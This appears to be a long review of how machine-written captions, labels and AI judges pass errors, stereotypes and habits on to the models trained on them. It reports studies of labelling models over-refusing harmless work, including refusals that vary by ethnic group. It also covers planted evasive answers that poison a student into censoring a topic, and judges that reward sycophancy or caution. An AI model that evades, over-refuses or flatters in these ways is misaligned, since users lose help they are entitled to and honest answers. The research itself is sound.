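Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than detail. Their best evidence is that brief, accurate captions (0.320) beat detailed captions in which every sentence had been altered (0.300), even though the detailed ones were nearly three times as long. Extra detail also helped less when the captions were accurate. But detailed captions with half their sentences altered (0.324) did slightly better than brief captions with no alterations. A developer choosing between a cautious captioner and a more detailed one therefore can't assume that precision always wins, because it depends on how often the detailed one is wrong.

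The experiment may also understate the damage that a real captioner's inventions do. The altered sentences contained a variety of mistakes, whereas a captioner may make a systematic error, such as giving every flower of one kind the same wrong name.

In a second test, Cheng and colleagues ran three captioning models on 118,000 photographs. BLIP-2's captions mentioned an average of 2.1 things, and 93% of their statements were correct by an automatic measure. Captions from uform, a small model, mentioned 6.5 things but were only 83% accurate. LLaVA's mentioned 4.9 and were 91% accurate. On both image generators they tried, LLaVA's captions gave the best results and uform's the worst, so BLIP-2's sparse captions beat captions with three times as much detail. The automatic measure used a version of LLaVA to check the statements, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured LLaVA's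 captions. That would affect the accuracy figures but not how the captions ranked on the image generators.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, had two captioners write longer captions for 400,000 web images and used GPT-4o to check a sample for objects that weren't in the picture. LLaVA invented 17% of the objects it mentioned and Share-Captioner nearly 20%. The figure for the original web text was 19%, which undercuts the assumption that machine captions are especially prone to invention. But the machine captions mentioned more than six objects each, compared with about two in the web text. A typical machine caption therefore contained roughly one invented object, more than twice as many as a typical web caption.

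Even so, the machine captions made better training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator on each set and tested it with 800 prompts about position, colour, number and features such as open eyes. It got 36.5% right after training on web text, 38.8% after LLaVA's captions and 41.5% after Share-Captioner's. Share-Captioner invented more than LLaVA but produced the better generator, perhaps because its captions were about 30% longer. With 800 prompts, the gap between the two captioners could be due to chance, so the result neither refutes nor supports Cheng and colleagues.

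Yu and colleagues also checked whether training evens out the differences between captioners. They fine-tuned two copies of the generator from the same starting point and random seed, changing only the captions, and measured how far apart the copies' predictions were. The distance grew at first and then levelled off, so small differences between captioners persisted through fine-tuning, although users wouldn't necessarily notice the difference in predictions.

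### Lost names, species and actions

Names are especially easy to lose because a captioner can usually describe a thing accurately without identifying it. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) shows pairs of original and machine captions. In one pair, the original web text identified a "Legacy Power Wagon Extended Conversion", and the machine caption called it a red truck on a dirt road. The machine caption is accurate, so a check for invented objects would not flag it, but a generator trained on it would not learn the vehicle's name from it. But in another pair, the machine caption kept the name of a 1929 Ford Model A roadster.

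Meta's Xray-Visual project measured how this kind of loss affects a student, though its model recognizes images and videos rather than generating them. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the text that Instagram users had written for their videos with captions from an internal Meta model. Performance at matching videos with descriptions improved by 6% on a standard benchmark, but performance at recognizing human actions fell by 4% on the Kinetics benchmark when the model trained on machine captions alone.

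Mishra and colleagues first suspected repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3% of the video captions, and had a Llama model rewrite them. This improved the matching of videos and descriptions by a further 4%. They eventually attributed the loss in action recognition to the missing hashtags. Someone who posts a dance video often tags it with the name of the dance, whereas a captioner may describe only people moving in a studio. When they trained the model on machine captions and hashtags together, with equal weight on each, it recovered its performance on Kinetics and kept the gains in matching. The recovery supports their explanation, although the combined training also gave the model more text to learn from.

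Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *BIOCAP*. They trained a model to identify organisms from about a million pictures labelled with species names, and then added machine captions to those names. They varied the captioner's instructions and background information.

| Captions added to the species names | Average accuracy at identifying species |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
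| Plain request for a short description | 27.0% |
| Request to focus on the organism's traits | 30.8% |
| The same, with example descriptions | 31.8% |
| The same, with examples and facts from Wikipedia | 33.8% |

The student did worse with captions from the plain request than with no captions, even though it still had every species name. Some of those captions were vague and others were wrong. The captioner described the common elbow orchid, whose flower resembles an insect, as "a tiny bug-like shape" on a stick. Given the extra information, it correctly described small, insect-like flowers on a slender stem.

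The instructions given to the captioner affected accuracy more than the choice of captioner did. With the full instructions, captions from five models in three families gave accuracies between 31.7% and 34.1%, a range of 2.4 points, while the plain and full requests differed by 6.8 points. This suggests that a captioner's blind spot comes partly from missing context, which developers can often supply.

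The remedy works less well where little has been written about a species. Wikipedia had usable descriptions for only about 30% of the species and other groups in the larger collection these pictures came from. Captions for the covered species still raised the student's accuracy on the rest from 43.5% to 46.6%, apparently because it learned to look for traits such as beak shape or leaf pattern.

Dishes, festivals and buildings from outside the West might be affected in the same way if a captioner's training data covers them poorly. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues tested for that, and the Stable Diffusion 3 experiment couldn't have detected it. A fairly simple experiment could compare generators trained on original text, on machine captions and on a mix of the two, using prompts that name such things and judges who know what they look like.

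### How good were the original captions?

Defenders of recaptioning can reply that the original text is usually worse. Much of it is advertising, jokes or file numbers, and even captions that do describe the image rarely mention the background or the position of objects. One picture in *Stretching Each Dollar* originally had the caption "Blood Donor Cats". An image generator can learn more about cats from the machine caption, which described a cat with a white nose looking up.

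*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports improvements across the board after fine-tuning an image model on machine captions. In *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), a model trained on an equal mix of original and long machine captions followed prompts better than one trained on the original captions alone. Together with the results from OpenAI, Stable Diffusion 3 and Yu and colleagues, these findings make a strong case that recaptioning helps with ordinary requests.

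The benchmark improvements are a weaker argument for discarding the original text, because these benchmarks mostly reward correct combinations of common things, and a model could improve on them while losing thousands of rare names. Several of the improvements also came from mixtures, so a developer doesn't have to choose one source. The strongest argument against mixing is OpenAI's finding that a model trained with 35% original text did much worse than one trained with 5%. But that result is based on CLIP scores, and the original text was raw web text that nobody had sorted into useful and useless.

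More recent methods try to extract the useful part of the web text. In *BLIP3-KALE*, Awadalla, Xue and colleagues (2024) used language models to merge detailed machine captions with facts from the web text, then trained a specialized captioner to produce such captions for 218 million images. Training on the merged captions improved models on tasks that combine images and language. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes another captioner trained to include factual knowledge, whose captions worked better than both web text and other machine captions. The models trained on these captions interpret images rather than generate them, so the benefit for image generators is plausible but less certain.

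*Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report on a recent image generator, describes a pipeline that keeps several captions for each picture and records where each one came from. Its developers use CLIP to score how well the web text fits the picture. When the score is in the middle range, from 0.30 to 0.65, a captioner writes a new caption using both the picture and the web text. The new caption can therefore include a name that the captioner would not have recognized.

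The scoring model can have blind spots too. If CLIP has never learned a village's name, an accurate caption containing little besides that name may score too low to be used, and the pipeline would then lose the only text that identified the place.

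## Gender, race and stereotype in machine-written captions

A captioner that describes people can add a stereotype, for instance by calling a figure on a building site a man when the picture doesn't show the person's gender. It can leave out a group by never mentioning that someone is Black or elderly. It can also slant a description, calling the same posture relaxed in one person and suspicious in another.

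A student model that writes captions could copy these habits directly. They are harder to see in an image generator. If the captioner guesses "man" for faceless figures and some of them are women, the word becomes a less reliable instruction. If it never names a group, users lose control over how often that group appears, as with the night-time streets. The effect of a loaded word, such as "luxurious" for the bathrooms, shows only when a user types it. A generator trained on captions that mostly applied "suspicious" to dark-skinned men would tend to draw dark-skinned men when asked for a suspicious person.

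### When captioners guess

How often a captioner guesses a person's gender depends on what it is asked. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four open models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked what the person was doing, two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 hardly ever mentioned gender. LLaVA called the worker male in 80% of the pictures of delivery drivers, 57% of those of cleaners and 43% of those of florists.

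When asked to guess "male or female", the neutral models also tended to choose male. All four chose male for at least 88% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. The models were therefore not simply repeating stereotypes about each job. They consistently guessed female for only one of the 15 occupations, makeup artist.

Recent captioners make few mistakes when gender is visible. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six models on 2,130 COCO photographs, half of men and half of women. The error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. But captions that didn't mention gender counted as correct, so a model could also score well by omitting it.

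Example captions can shift this balance. After eight examples showing only men, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 made 1.9 points more errors on women than on men. After eight showing only women, it made 2.1 points more errors on men. The captions' CLIP scores hardly changed, so a developer who chose examples by that score would probably miss the shift.

### What longer captions did to their students

*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies that follow a bias from the labeller to the model trained on its captions. It compares COCO's short human captions with three sets of enriched captions for the same photographs.

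GPT-4 with vision wrote the ShareGPT4V captions. For FuseCap, several vision models extracted details from each picture, and ChatGPT combined them with the original caption. For CapsFusion, a small captioning model, BLIP, wrote a caption that ChatGPT merged with the original. The ShareGPT4V caption for a photograph of a girl eating at a table adds a man on a couch and the inference that this is "a family setting".

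Hirota and colleagues measured gender bias in three ways. First, they counted the captions that called a woman a man or the reverse. Second, they removed all gendered words and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining text. Their score, called LIC, compares this classifier's success with the success of one trained on human captions. Third, they measured the average difference in how often captions mentioned an object in pictures of men and in pictures of women. They measured hallucination by counting the captions that mentioned at least one object missing from the picture, using COCO's list of 80 kinds of object.

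They then fine-tuned a copy of BLIP on each set and scored the captions each copy wrote for new photographs. Each cell in the table gives the score of the training captions, then the score of the copy's captions. Higher scores are worse.

| Training captions | Gender errors | Gender clues (LIC) | Object gap between men and women | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7 |
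| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5 |
| FuseCap | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 |
| CapsFusion | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2 |

The students trained on ShareGPT4V and FuseCap scored much worse than the one trained on human captions, except on gender errors, where the differences were small. All the students started from the same model and saw the same photographs, so the differences probably come from the captions and are good evidence of transfer.

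Hirota and colleagues also conclude that, on average, the students amplified gender bias by 31% and hallucination by 60%. The evidence for this is weaker, because the student trained on human captions also scored worse than its training captions. Those captions scored zero on most measures only because human captions were the standard for comparison.

Subtracting the scores of the student trained on human captions, a rough calculation suggests that the other students inherited only part of their captioners' bias. On LIC, the ShareGPT4V student was 8.8 points worse than the student trained on human captions, while its training captions were 17.4 points worse than the human ones. For FuseCap, the student was 11.8 points worse and the captions 14.3. Gender errors and invented objects followed the same pattern. Only the object gap grew, with ShareGPT4V's excess over COCO rising from 17.9 points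 in the captions to 22.7 in the student.

LIC also can't distinguish a stereotype from an accurate detail. If a man is wearing a tie, a caption that mentions it helps the classifier predict his gender, and ShareGPT4V's captions, about 15 times as long as COCO's, had more room for such details. The object gap doesn't always follow stereotypes either. ShareGPT4V's captions were more likely to mention a handbag when it appeared with a man, perhaps because it seems more noteworthy there. The study is therefore stronger evidence that students inherit a captioner's uneven attention to men and women than that they inherit its prejudices. It covers only gender, and its students write captions, so image generators trained on the same captions might behave differently.

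### The LAION-400M audit

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million web images paired with text, and developers have used it to train CLIP-style models and image generators. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audited how the collection represents people. The researchers used YOLO11, a detection program, to draw 277 million boxes around people, and kept the 200 million that were at least 30 pixels on each side.

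Three small models that handle images and text then labelled apparent gender in three million boxes and apparent race or ethnicity in seven million. The researchers trained two classifiers, mostly on cases where all three models agreed, and used them to label every box. They marked each person with a red frame, and a larger model, InternVL3-8B, then wrote a caption for that person.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. More than half had no clear race label. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times the share showing Black people, the next largest group.

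The audit's largest disparities are in the original web text. Girrbach and colleagues looked for images whose text contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" or "suspect". Men's share of these images was 57% higher than their share of the whole collection. Black people's share was 51% higher and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, while white people's was 22% lower. Of the non-neutral text with images of men, 33% was negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people.

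The machine-written captions had similar disparities but far fewer crime words. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of the captions for any group contained one, but the rate was nearly three times as high for men as for women, and twice as high for Middle Eastern people as for white people. The captions were also less positive about men and Middle Eastern people, though about equally positive about Black and white people. The researchers had told the captioner to avoid "subjective or emotional descriptions", so a captioner asked to convey atmosphere might do worse.

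Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the data is hard to separate from bias in the captioner. Pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict, so even an accurate caption sounds negative. They conclude that the captioner's own effect was not pronounced. That is plausible, given how rare the crime words were, but comparing captions of different pictures can't show whether it is true.

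A better test keeps the scene nearly the same and changes only the person. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used parallel images of this kind. It lists "prison", "criminal" and "unmotivated" among the words that an older model, InstructBLIP, associated with Black people, and "tolerant" and "open-minded" among those it associated with white people. Such words may be rarer in plain captions, because how often a model uses them depends partly on the question.

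### How much of the students' bias the data explains

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether gender bias in the data predicts gender bias in models. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated what share of the images whose web text used the word showed women. They compared this share with how strongly CLIP models associated the word with women and with how often two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion drew a woman for it.

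Words that accompanied more pictures of women in the data tended to have a stronger link with women in the models, and a straight-line fit explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation between categories. This doesn't mean that the data caused 60% to 70% of the bias, because a generator that drew 20 percentage points fewer women in every category would fit a straight line just as well. Stable Diffusion did draw mostly men for many categories in which the data showed mostly women. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white.

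If models learn gender associations from the words that accompany pictures, a captioner that changes those words could change the associations. But the models compared here had learned from web text, and the audit did not train any models on InternVL's captions.

The audit itself depends on labelling models. In a check of 648 images by two people, the gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the human annotators had chosen "unclear". For race, the classifier agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

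InternVL3-2B, one of the three models used to produce the classifiers' training labels, also classified the gender of people in Stable Diffusion's images. If it tends to misclassify people in certain jobs as men, the same error could affect the measurements of both the data and Stable Diffusion, making the two look more alike.

### Evidence against automatic amplification

Training on a biased model's output does not always make the next model more biased. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced a growing share of the photographs in two collections with images Stable Diffusion generated from the original captions. They trained CLIP-style models on one collection, which had about 2.8 million images, and captioning models on the other, COCO.

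As generated pictures replaced photographs, the gap in how well the CLIP-style models found the right picture for a caption widened across age groups but narrowed between men and women. The gap between lighter and darker skin did not change, and half of the tests of these models showed no clear trend. One captioning model's LIC score for skin tone rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while another's began and ended at 2.2.

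Chen and colleagues suggest that the photographs may already have been about as skewed as the generated pictures. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which may have hidden traits that the next model would otherwise have learned. Generators that draw clearer faces could let later models learn those traits.

The experiment gives reason to doubt any general rule that bias grows with each generation of models. Because it replaced images rather than captions, it doesn't show what happens when a captioner rewrites the text.

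### Whether to name gender and race

A captioner's designer has to decide whether captions should mention gender and race. Without an instruction, what gets mentioned depends on the captioner's habits. People tend to mention what they find unusual. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) cites research showing that people name someone's race more often when that person isn't white. Captioners can have the same habit. In *VisBias* (2025), "asian" is among the words that distinguish several models' descriptions of Asian people from their descriptions of white men.

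In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that the web captions used to train Stable Diffusion named the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. This matters because, when a prompt asks for a mechanic without naming a gender, the generator relies mainly on captions that don't name one either, and women make up a smaller share of the mechanics in those pictures than in the training data overall.

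Seshadri and colleagues found that women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions left out gender. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated. Across 62 occupations, the generated pictures were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. The difference fell to 4.4 points when the comparison included only training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and left out gender.

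Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women. At the naming rates above, captions would leave out gender for 64 of the women and 560 of the men. A generator that reproduced this pattern would draw a woman for about 10% of gender-neutral prompts, half the share of women in the collection.

If the captioner never mentioned gender, the share of women would return to 20%, but the generator would no longer learn from these pictures what "a female mechanic" looks like. If every caption mentioned gender, the generator would have no neutral examples, and its response to a neutral prompt would be hard to predict. Mentioning gender in half the captions of women and half the captions of men would keep the share at 20% and still teach the generator what "female" means. A developer could do this by deleting gender words at random. This is only a calculation, and the deletions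 would not correct any imbalance in the collection itself.

Naming a group in the prompt can give users a lot of control over who appears in generated images. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) describes a test in which the image generator HiDream drew professional headshots. One generic prompt produced only three of 16 combinations of age, gender and race, and another produced only five. Prompts that named the combination produced all 16, and about 97% of the pictures matched the request.

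One argument against naming a person's race or gender is that the captioner will sometimes be wrong. The two human annotators in the LAION audit disagreed about apparent race, which shows that it is partly a matter of opinion, yet a caption presents it as fact. The caption format matters too, because a captioner that must fill in a gender field and cannot answer "unknown" has to make the same forced choice that led neutral models to call hairdressers men.

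Developers have made different choices about labelling gender and race. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models of the physical world, uses a caption format with fields for gender and skin tone. *InfiniHuman* (2025), a system that generates 3D people, used GPT-4o to identify gender, age and ethnicity. *SynthFaces* (2026), a collection of artificial faces, ignored race when matching faces with captions so that the captions would not carry racial associations.

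*MONET* (2026), a report on a large image collection, describes an audit in which a labelling model records gender, age and skin tone separately from the captions and is instructed to answer "unknown" when the picture doesn't show enough. Developers can use this record to measure and correct an imbalance without adding more guesses to the text the student model learns from. But the labelling model can still make errors in the record, and these could mislead developers.

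Checks on caption quality may miss these problems. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* that the instructions given to a captioner determine which biases enter a collection. Their audit measures features such as detail, repetition and whether the picture supports each claim, but not how captions treat different groups. Two AI judges check the claims against the picture. If a captioner guesses "man" from a hard hat and the judges make the same guess, the caption will pass.

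## Refusals and evasions by the labelling model

Labelling models sometimes decline tasks such as describing a face or classifying a message about suicide. They may apologize, give a warning or return nothing. If developers store that response as the label, the student may learn to refuse in the same words. If they delete the item, the student misses training on that subject, which may make it less capable there but doesn't teach it to refuse. A judge that never declines a task can still encourage refusals by scoring cautious answers above helpful ones.

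### Refusal text in the training data

Many refusals contain stock phrases, so developers usually search for those. In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023), the developers deleted samples containing phrases such as "As an AI" from a set of machine-written questions and answers. This removed 1–2% of the samples, which would be one or two thousand of the 107,000 in the largest version.

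A share that small could still matter. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 examples normally used to teach a model to reason and added a few questions about Taiwan, each paired with an evasive answer from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the mixture and asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

With ten evasive answers in the data, about 1% of the total, the student evaded 82% of the questions. With 30, it evaded 95.5%. When the researchers replaced each of the ten answers with the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%. The student also evaded sensitive questions about other subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the evasion.

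This is good evidence that a student copies refusals from its training text, but the researchers planted those refusals, all on one subject. Accidental refusals scattered over many subjects might teach a weaker habit. The student also copied whole answers, so this was distillation and didn't involve a judge or captioner.

Searching for common refusal phrases would have missed most of R1's evasions. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that R1 evades, and in 97.3% of cases it gave a stock statement favourable to China instead of refusing. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in instruction and preference datasets, describes a classifier meant to catch more varied wording, trained partly on refusals rewritten in different styles, some more empathetic.

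Refusal text probably does less harm in an image generator's captions. If a portrait's caption is an apology for not identifying people, the generator learns to connect faces with a sentence that users are unlikely to type. The effect is much the same as deleting the picture from the training data.

### Inherited political silence

The political subjects a model avoids depend partly on who made it. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, questioned 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found refusals and selective omissions in models from all regions, mostly suited to each developer's domestic audience. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political prompts with negligible malicious intent. These studies show that models that could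 be used for labelling avoid some political subjects, but they didn't test whether models trained on their annotations do the same.

Models trained on R1's output may not pick up its habit of evading questions. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 questions that R1 evades, and the models evaded between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. The most likely explanation is that few of the samples touched on these subjects, since ten examples were enough to create the habit in the Taiwan experiment.

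*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports a different result for three of the same students. On prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, more than 44% of their outputs skipped the usual reasoning without containing a refusal phrase, which the paper treats as a form of censorship. Naseh and colleagues counted an output only if it ended in a refusal or a stock statement, and they used different prompts, so the two figures measure different things.

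A third audit, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), found little outright censorship in the full R1 model, less than an earlier study had found in the distilled versions. It suggests that the full and distilled versions may have had different filters. It also found that R1's reasoning and final answers differed most on politically sensitive prompts, so counting refusals alone would understate the suppression. To trace a distilled model's evasions to R1, researchers would also need to test the Qwen or Llama model it started from, which may have its own tendencies on political topics.

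All of this evidence concerns copied answers. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of political silence passed on through preference labels, captions or quality scores. It could happen in principle, because a judge that consistently preferred answers without a certain fact would teach the student to leave that fact out. One could test this by having judge models from different countries rank the same answers to political questions, then training one student on each set of rankings.

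### What goes missing when a labeller declines

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) measured refusals of a basic captioning request. They gave 18 models pictures of written instructions, some for harmful acts and some for harmless ones, with the prompt "Describe the image." Selected results show how much refusals varied between models.

| Captioner | Refused when the text was harmful | Refused when the text was harmless |
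|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 35.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0% |

GPT-5 mostly just answered, and gave a useful description with a warning in only 2.2% of cases, so its low rate doesn't mean that it handled the harmful text carefully. The pictures contained text, so the figures may not apply to photographs of nudity or injury.

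Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models questions about pictured people, such as what positive qualities the models could see. Four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. The test used only ten generated pictures per group, but the gaps persisted with real photographs.

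Suppose a developer had 1,000 pictures of Asian people and 1,000 of Middle Eastern people, and Phi refused to caption them at these rates. Deleting the uncaptioned pictures would leave 353 of Asian people and 509 of Middle Eastern people, so the Asian share would fall from 50% to 41%. Plain requests for captions probably cause fewer refusals than questions about character, so the real shift would probably be smaller.

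*HourVideo* (2024), a benchmark of questions about long videos, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro left 16.45% of the questions unanswered, including every question about 55 of the 500 videos. The paper gives content filters and privacy as possible reasons. GPT-4 and an open LLaVA model, which were asked instead to caption one-minute segments, each captioned more than 96% of them.

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in one subject. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B classify 200 prompts by topic and by what the user wanted. It failed on eight, or 4%, each time writing a refusal or a message of support instead of the classification. All eight were among the 22 prompts about self-harm marked as harmful, so the failure rate there was 36%. A developer who dropped the failures would lose over a third of those examples,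 in an area where good training data matters a great deal.

Some developers write prompts meant to prevent refusals. *FaceLLM* (2025) collected face descriptions from ChatGPT using a system prompt that explained the task, because the model might otherwise have declined. Other developers discard the refusals. *VIEScore* (2023), a method for scoring generated images with GPT-4V, used keyword matching to remove replies in which the model declined to judge a picture because it seemed to show a real person. This filtering was part of an evaluation, but in a training pipeline the same step would remove realistic pictures of people.

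Another option is to build a new captioner, such as JoyCaption, an open model for captioning the training data of image generators. Its developer complains that ChatGPT is "expensive and heavily censored" and that open alternatives such as CogVLM, the captioner for Stable Diffusion 3, do very badly on sexual images. A captioner that accepts every picture can therefore still leave a gap in the training data if it describes some of them poorly.

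Developers can also create gaps on purpose. *Safe-LLaVA* (2026) removed biometric details about people from the training text to protect privacy. The other work in this part shows that labelling models refuse, and sometimes that labels are missing as a result. None of it trained a student on data with and without the declined items, so the effect on students remains a prediction. If a developer uses the original web text for declined pictures, the student would still learn something about them, but from captions with the faults and stereotypes described earlier.

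### Judges that reward caution

Excessive refusal predates the widespread use of AI judges. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how several chat models of 2023, most notably Llama 2, refused innocent questions containing words such as "kill", and reports that the problem has since become less prominent. Human raters can also reward evasion. Anthropic's developers had seen this in earlier work, and they designed Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model compares answers using written principles, partly to produce a student model that explains its objections instead of evading the question.

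OpenAI used a model to grade refusals by style, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reproduces the instructions. One category covers a bare apology and a statement that the model can't help. Another, for people in distress, requires the response to apologize in a way that acknowledges their feelings and to encourage them to seek help, but forbids specific phone numbers. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) converted a grader's judgments into a reward using fitted weights. If a student model trained this way always apologizes in the same style, the cause is probably the developer's instructions, not the grader's own dispositions.

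*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that AI judges favoured refusals that offered some help over those that only stated an inability to comply. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of excessive refusal, describes models that labelled as toxic a question about which stock trading methods are illegal, apparently because of the word "illegal". Neither finding covers models trained on the judges' labels.

A scorer can encourage refusals even if it has no preference for caution. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, scored the safety of an answer as 1 minus its highest harmfulness rating. A one-line refusal scores almost perfectly, so a student trained only on harmful prompts can score well by refusing everything. Kim and Kumar therefore added harmless prompts, with a separate helpfulness reward that came partly from a GPT-5 mini judge that discouraged refusals.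 Their student balanced safety and helpfulness better than other open models of its size and type, but they also changed how it learned to reason, so this result can't be attributed to the judge alone.

Lyu and Rahmani come closest to directly testing whether a judge's labels make a student refuse more. They trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on 443 pairs of answers, using two sets of labels and changing only the labels between runs. One set came from Llama 3.3 70B acting as a judge. For the other, the same Llama model answered narrower questions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and fixed rules turned its responses into preferences. The two sets differed on 93 pairs.

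| Labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Fixed rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench and were chosen to look unsafe. The judge's labels had no detectable effect on how often the student refused them, while the rule-based labels reduced refusals by almost five points. The students differed only in their labels, so this is clear evidence that labels can change how often a student refuses. The result doesn't show that the judge was biased towards caution, though many of its 93 reversals probably favoured the refusal, because most of the rule-based labels ranked a helpful answer above an unnecessary refusal.

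The rule-based labels may also have erred towards caution. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's classifications with the majority view of six human raters on the separate set of 200 prompts. In 43 cases, Llama reported a request for step-by-step instructions where the raters saw none, and it never made the opposite mistake. Under the rules, answering such a request on a sensitive topic counts as harmful, so this error should favour refusals. Yet the student trained on the rule-based labels refused less. One possible reason is that Llama also identified an educational purpose more often than the raters did, which can favour answering. Another is that few of the 443 training pairs were cases where either error changed the label.

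## Preference labels and the tastes of the AI judge

A student model trained on an AI judge's verdicts may write longer answers, use more jargon or stop answering questions it could answer before. Researchers have measured many preferences that could cause these changes, both in judges and in the reward models that learn from preference labels. Far fewer have trained students on different judges' verdicts and compared the results. The largest such experiment found that a judge's general leanings carry over to the student much more than the judge's knowledge does.

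### The AI feedback pipeline

In early preference training, people made all the comparisons. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that choosing the best of several answers is much easier than writing a good one, but still takes a person's time.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the student trains on the revisions. A model then chooses between answers, and its choices replace human labels about harmfulness. Other developers soon used AI labels for general quality too. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback.

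Tulu 3, the Allen Institute model mentioned earlier, is a typical case. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developers had a range of strong models answer 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The developers then used DPO to train the student to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over a lower-scoring one.

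Some developers repeat the labelling and training so that the student learns from its own latest answers. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote five answers to each prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then scored all six side by side, from 0 to 6. The researchers paired answers that scored at least 5 with answers at least two points lower, trained the student on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the updated student. They accepted a one-point gap when the student's answer beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.

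A judge can also score answers while the student trains, as Qwen3 32B did for Olmo 3. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) applies this method to medical and scientific questions, with judges as small as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It tracks how often a judge gives tied scores, because under GRPO the student gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores.

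### Features that judges overrate

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features that a judge might mistake for quality: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

Real answers that differ in one of these features usually differ in other ways too. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to tone that feature down. Since the model had rewritten both versions, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, and three chat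 models acting as judges.

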